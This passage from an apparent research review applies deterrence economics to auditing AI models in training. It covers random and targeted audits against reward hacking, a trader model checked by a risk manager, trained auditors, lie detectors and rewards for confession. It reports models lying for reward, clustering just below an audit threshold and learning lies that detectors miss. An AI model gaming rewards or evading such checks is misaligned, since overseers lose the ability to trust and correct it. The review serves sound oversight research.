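Noise in the training signal is another possible cause. These runs did not divide advantages by the standard deviation, so large fines had their full effect. At an audit rate of 2%, only about ten of the 512 responses in an update are audited, and at the start only about one of those has enough rent to be fined. If that response's rent is half a unit above the tolerance, the fine is 25, and the other seven responses in its group each gain about 3.6 in advantage, regardless of their content.

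The lowest advantage in the runs was −28.7 at an audit rate of 2%, −7.5 at 20% and −1.3 without audits. Wang and colleagues attribute part of their result to a few fined responses dominating each update. If they are right, the disadvantage of rare audits comes from the training method and might shrink with larger batches of responses.

Li and colleagues provide some support for this explanation. In a second set of programming tasks, they audited 28% of the passing responses and enlarged the corrections so that the average update matched that of a full audit. Accuracy on new problems was 8.0 to 11.5 points lower than with their best method. A full audit came within about two points of that method. The loss came from the randomness of the corrections and from which groups the researchers audited. In a single run, choosing the groups by the number of passes recovered most of the lost accuracy.

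Unlike the win rate, rent's share of the gain in proxy reward was nearly the same at both audit rates, at 20% with 2% audits and 21% with 5% audits. By this measure, rare severe audits deterred as well as more frequent ones, as Becker would predict, but the answers improved less under the rare audits. The measure isn't neutral, since audited models train partly on the gold reward it uses. Still, the two results together fit noisy updates better than a model that responds more to certainty than to severity.

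The deterrent was also less all-or-nothing than the theory implies. In shorter trials, the expected fine pF was set at 0.1, 0.3 and 1. At the first two values, extra rent should still be profitable, yet the audits closed 17% and 20% of the gap in rent between no audits and a full audit. At 1, where extra rent just stops being profitable, they closed 44%. A calculating reporter would ignore a fine that leaves lying profitable, but a model that updates in small steps learns to lie more slowly under such a fine.

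Wang and colleagues tested for invented facts only in models trained without audits. The experiment therefore shows that audits can reduce unearned reward, but not that they made the models fabricate less.

### Audits triggered by disagreement

The same experiment included a targeted scheme with a fine of 20, which audited a response whenever the proxy rated it much higher than a second reward model from another family did. The researchers set the threshold to select 5% of responses at the start. As training changed the model, the two reward models' ratings diverged more often, and the share of responses audited rose to 8.2%.

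Targeted audits produced a win rate of 73.1%, the highest of any scheme that audited only some responses, but they used more audits than random checks at the 5% rate. Per thousand audits, the win rate rose by 0.26 points with targeting and 0.28 points with random checks. The two schemes' win rates differed by about two points, which could be due to chance.

A developer that can't afford an uncertain number of audits has a reason to prefer random ones, because their cost is fixed. Li and colleagues found random audits much less effective than targeted ones, but the penalty in their study only equalled the gain from a false report. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the fine was large enough, given the audit rate, that random checks could make extra rent unprofitable.

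The model may also have started to avoid the threshold, as the earlier section on adapting reporters would suggest. Tax researchers look for this by checking whether unusually many taxpayers report figures just inside a limit. Wang and colleagues ran the same test and found 3.7% more responses than expected just below the audit threshold. Under random audits, which have no threshold to avoid, the excess was 0.1%. The interval for the difference runs from −0.2% to 7.6%, so the evidence is weak. Any avoidance was also small, since the number of audits rose.

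### Checking one claim instead of four

An auditor can also save work by checking only part of each report. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) prompted two copies of GPT-4.1, without further training, to act as a trader and a risk manager. The trader proposed a transaction and made four claims about it, such as that its risk was within the limit. The manager audited 30% of proposals and checked one, two or all four randomly chosen claims, depending on the version of the experiment. Each version ran for 1,000 proposals.

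| Claims checked per audit | Audits that found a problem | Approved proposals that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 22% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 26% | 1.0% |

Checking one claim therefore seemed to work as well as checking four. Bańka and Chudziak suggest that a trader who doesn't know which claim the manager will check has to be honest about all of them.

Their model lets honest and false reports cost different amounts to prepare. Let P be the chance that the manager detects a false report, V the trader's gain from a bad approval, L the penalty, and C_h and C_f the costs of an honest and a false report. Honesty pays at least as well when

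−C_h ≥ (1 − P)V − PL − C_f,

P(V + L) ≥ V + C_h − C_f.

The paper prints the formula with the signs reversed on the effort terms for honest and false reports. The error matters whenever honest reports take more work, as they do for a coding model that has to run its tests before describing the results. Suppose V is 1, L is 2, and the effort is 0.4 for an honest report and 0.1 for a false one. The correct formula gives a required detection probability of 1.3/3, or 43%. The printed one gives 0.7/3, or 23%, at which lying would still be profitable.

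By the correct formula, the audits in the experiment were too rare to deter a calculating trader. If the two reports cost about the same, the standard payoffs of V = 1 and L = 2 require a detection probability of 33%. Auditing 30% of proposals falls short of that even when the manager checks all four claims. If the manager checks only one claim and the trader lies about only one, the probability is 7.5%. Bańka and Chudziak also tried V = 2 and L = 1, which requires 67%, yet only 0.4% of the approved proposals broke the rules.

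The trader was therefore probably honest for some other reason, such as GPT-4.1's training or the wording of its instructions. Bad approvals also stayed below 1% when the manager did no audits. If the threat of a check had kept the trader honest, checking more claims should have left fewer problems to find, but the share of audits that found one rose from zero to 26%. The experiment gives little reason to think that a single check would restrain a model that had learned to lie.

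### Training the auditor as well

Developers often use a second model as the auditor and train it too. Agarwal and colleagues study a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides which answers to challenge. If a bad answer is worth Ω to the solver and a successful challenge lowers its reward by D, good answers give it at least as much reward on average when the audit probability is at least Ω/D. This is the deterrence condition for a liar who keeps his gain when caught.

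The auditor earns r for catching a bad answer, loses f for challenging a good one, and pays c for every audit. It is indifferent when the share of good answers is

(r − c)/(r + f).

With r = 1, f = 0.2 and c = 0.1, the share is 75%. Raising the auditor's reward for a catch to 4 increases the share to 93%. A heavier penalty for the solver only reduces the number of audits, as it did when the tax office did not receive the penalties. Training may not settle at this point, and the two models may keep reacting to each other.

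Agarwal and colleagues adjust the rewards during training. In their experiment, the solver was a model with 7 billion parameters that either wrote a program or declined to, and the auditor tried to write a test that the program would fail. After each round of training, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had recently given good results. The share of problems that the solver answered wrongly fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. It stayed at about 60% with fixed rewards or without a trained auditor.

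On 400 problems from another source, the same solver gave wrong answers to 57%, compared with 84% for a solver trained with a simple fixed reward. But it declined far more often and solved fewer problems overall. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong program is than no program. The researchers ran each version only once.

The experiment doesn't test whether a few audits are enough. The training program ran every attempted solution against the correct tests, so it detected wrong answers even when the auditor missed them. A developer with only a few reliable checks would have to estimate the rewards, and the result might be worse.

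### Lie detectors

Some developers could check every response cheaply with a *lie detector*, a small program that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether a response is deceptive. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used such a detector to decide which responses an expensive reviewer should see. The rest went to a cheap reviewer who preferred lies. The model earned a reward of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for a truthful answer and −1 for a detected lie.

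The gain from lying is 1 and the penalty is 2. If every lie had the same chance of detection, a rate of one in three would be enough to deter lying. Deterring the models took a much higher rate. A common reinforcement learning method produced a model that lied in 8% of its responses when the detector had caught 95% of lies before training, and in 93% when it had caught 57%. The change was abrupt, and most models trained with detectors below about 70% lied nearly all the time.

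A detector's detection rate is measured on the lies in the original data, but training favours the lies it misses. A detector that catches 70% of the original lies may catch very few of those the model tells after training. A random check doesn't have this weakness, because a response's wording doesn't affect its chance of being selected.

The rate of deception depended heavily on the training method. Models that learned from a fixed set of paired responses, and so could not try out their own lies, deceived in fewer than 25% of responses at realistic detection rates. A strong penalty for departing from the starting model, which was already fairly honest, also kept deception low when the detector caught about 70% of lies, but it may also limit what the model learns.

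In a follow-up study, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. When the detector caught 99% of lies in the training data, undetected deception fell from 34% of responses in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. This decline with model size was reliable only for detectors that caught at least 80% of lies, and the researchers had the budget for only a few runs with the largest model.

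They also tried a cheaper scheme that gives every flagged response −1, without sending it to a reviewer. With detectors that caught at least 90% of lies, undetected deception was roughly 10% to 20%, about the same as with the reviewer. But this scheme punishes honest answers that the detector flags by mistake. If a is the share of such answers, honesty earns 1 − 2a on average. Where d is the detection rate, a lie earns 2 − 3d, so honesty is at least as good when

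d ≥ (1 + 2a)/3.

The detector has to catch one lie in three if it never flags an honest answer, and two in three if it flags half of the honest answers. When the researchers trained the detector for a model with 8 billion parameters on different material from the model itself, it flagged up to half of the honest answers but caught 99% of lies, and the cheaper scheme still worked about as well as before. But punishing half of all honest answers may teach a model to avoid saying useful things, which these measurements of deception would not reveal.

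### Rewards for confessing

A developer could also offer a model a smaller penalty for admitting a lie, as Kaplow and Shavell's regulator did for factories. With the rewards that Cundy and Gleave used, a model that lies and doesn't confess earns 2 − 3p on average, where p is the chance that a lie is detected. Lying and then confessing has to earn at least that much, or training will favour staying silent, but less than the 1 earned by telling the truth, or training will favour lying and confessing over honesty.

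If half of all lies are detected, a model that lies and does not confess earns 0.5 on average. Any reward for confession between 0.5 and 1 then makes confessing better than staying silent but worse than answering honestly, which earns 1. If only 20% of lies are detected, staying silent earns 1.4 on average, so a reward high enough to produce confessions would also make a confessed lie earn more than an honest answer. Even with rewards for confession, the detection rate for lies in the remaining responses therefore has to exceed one in three.
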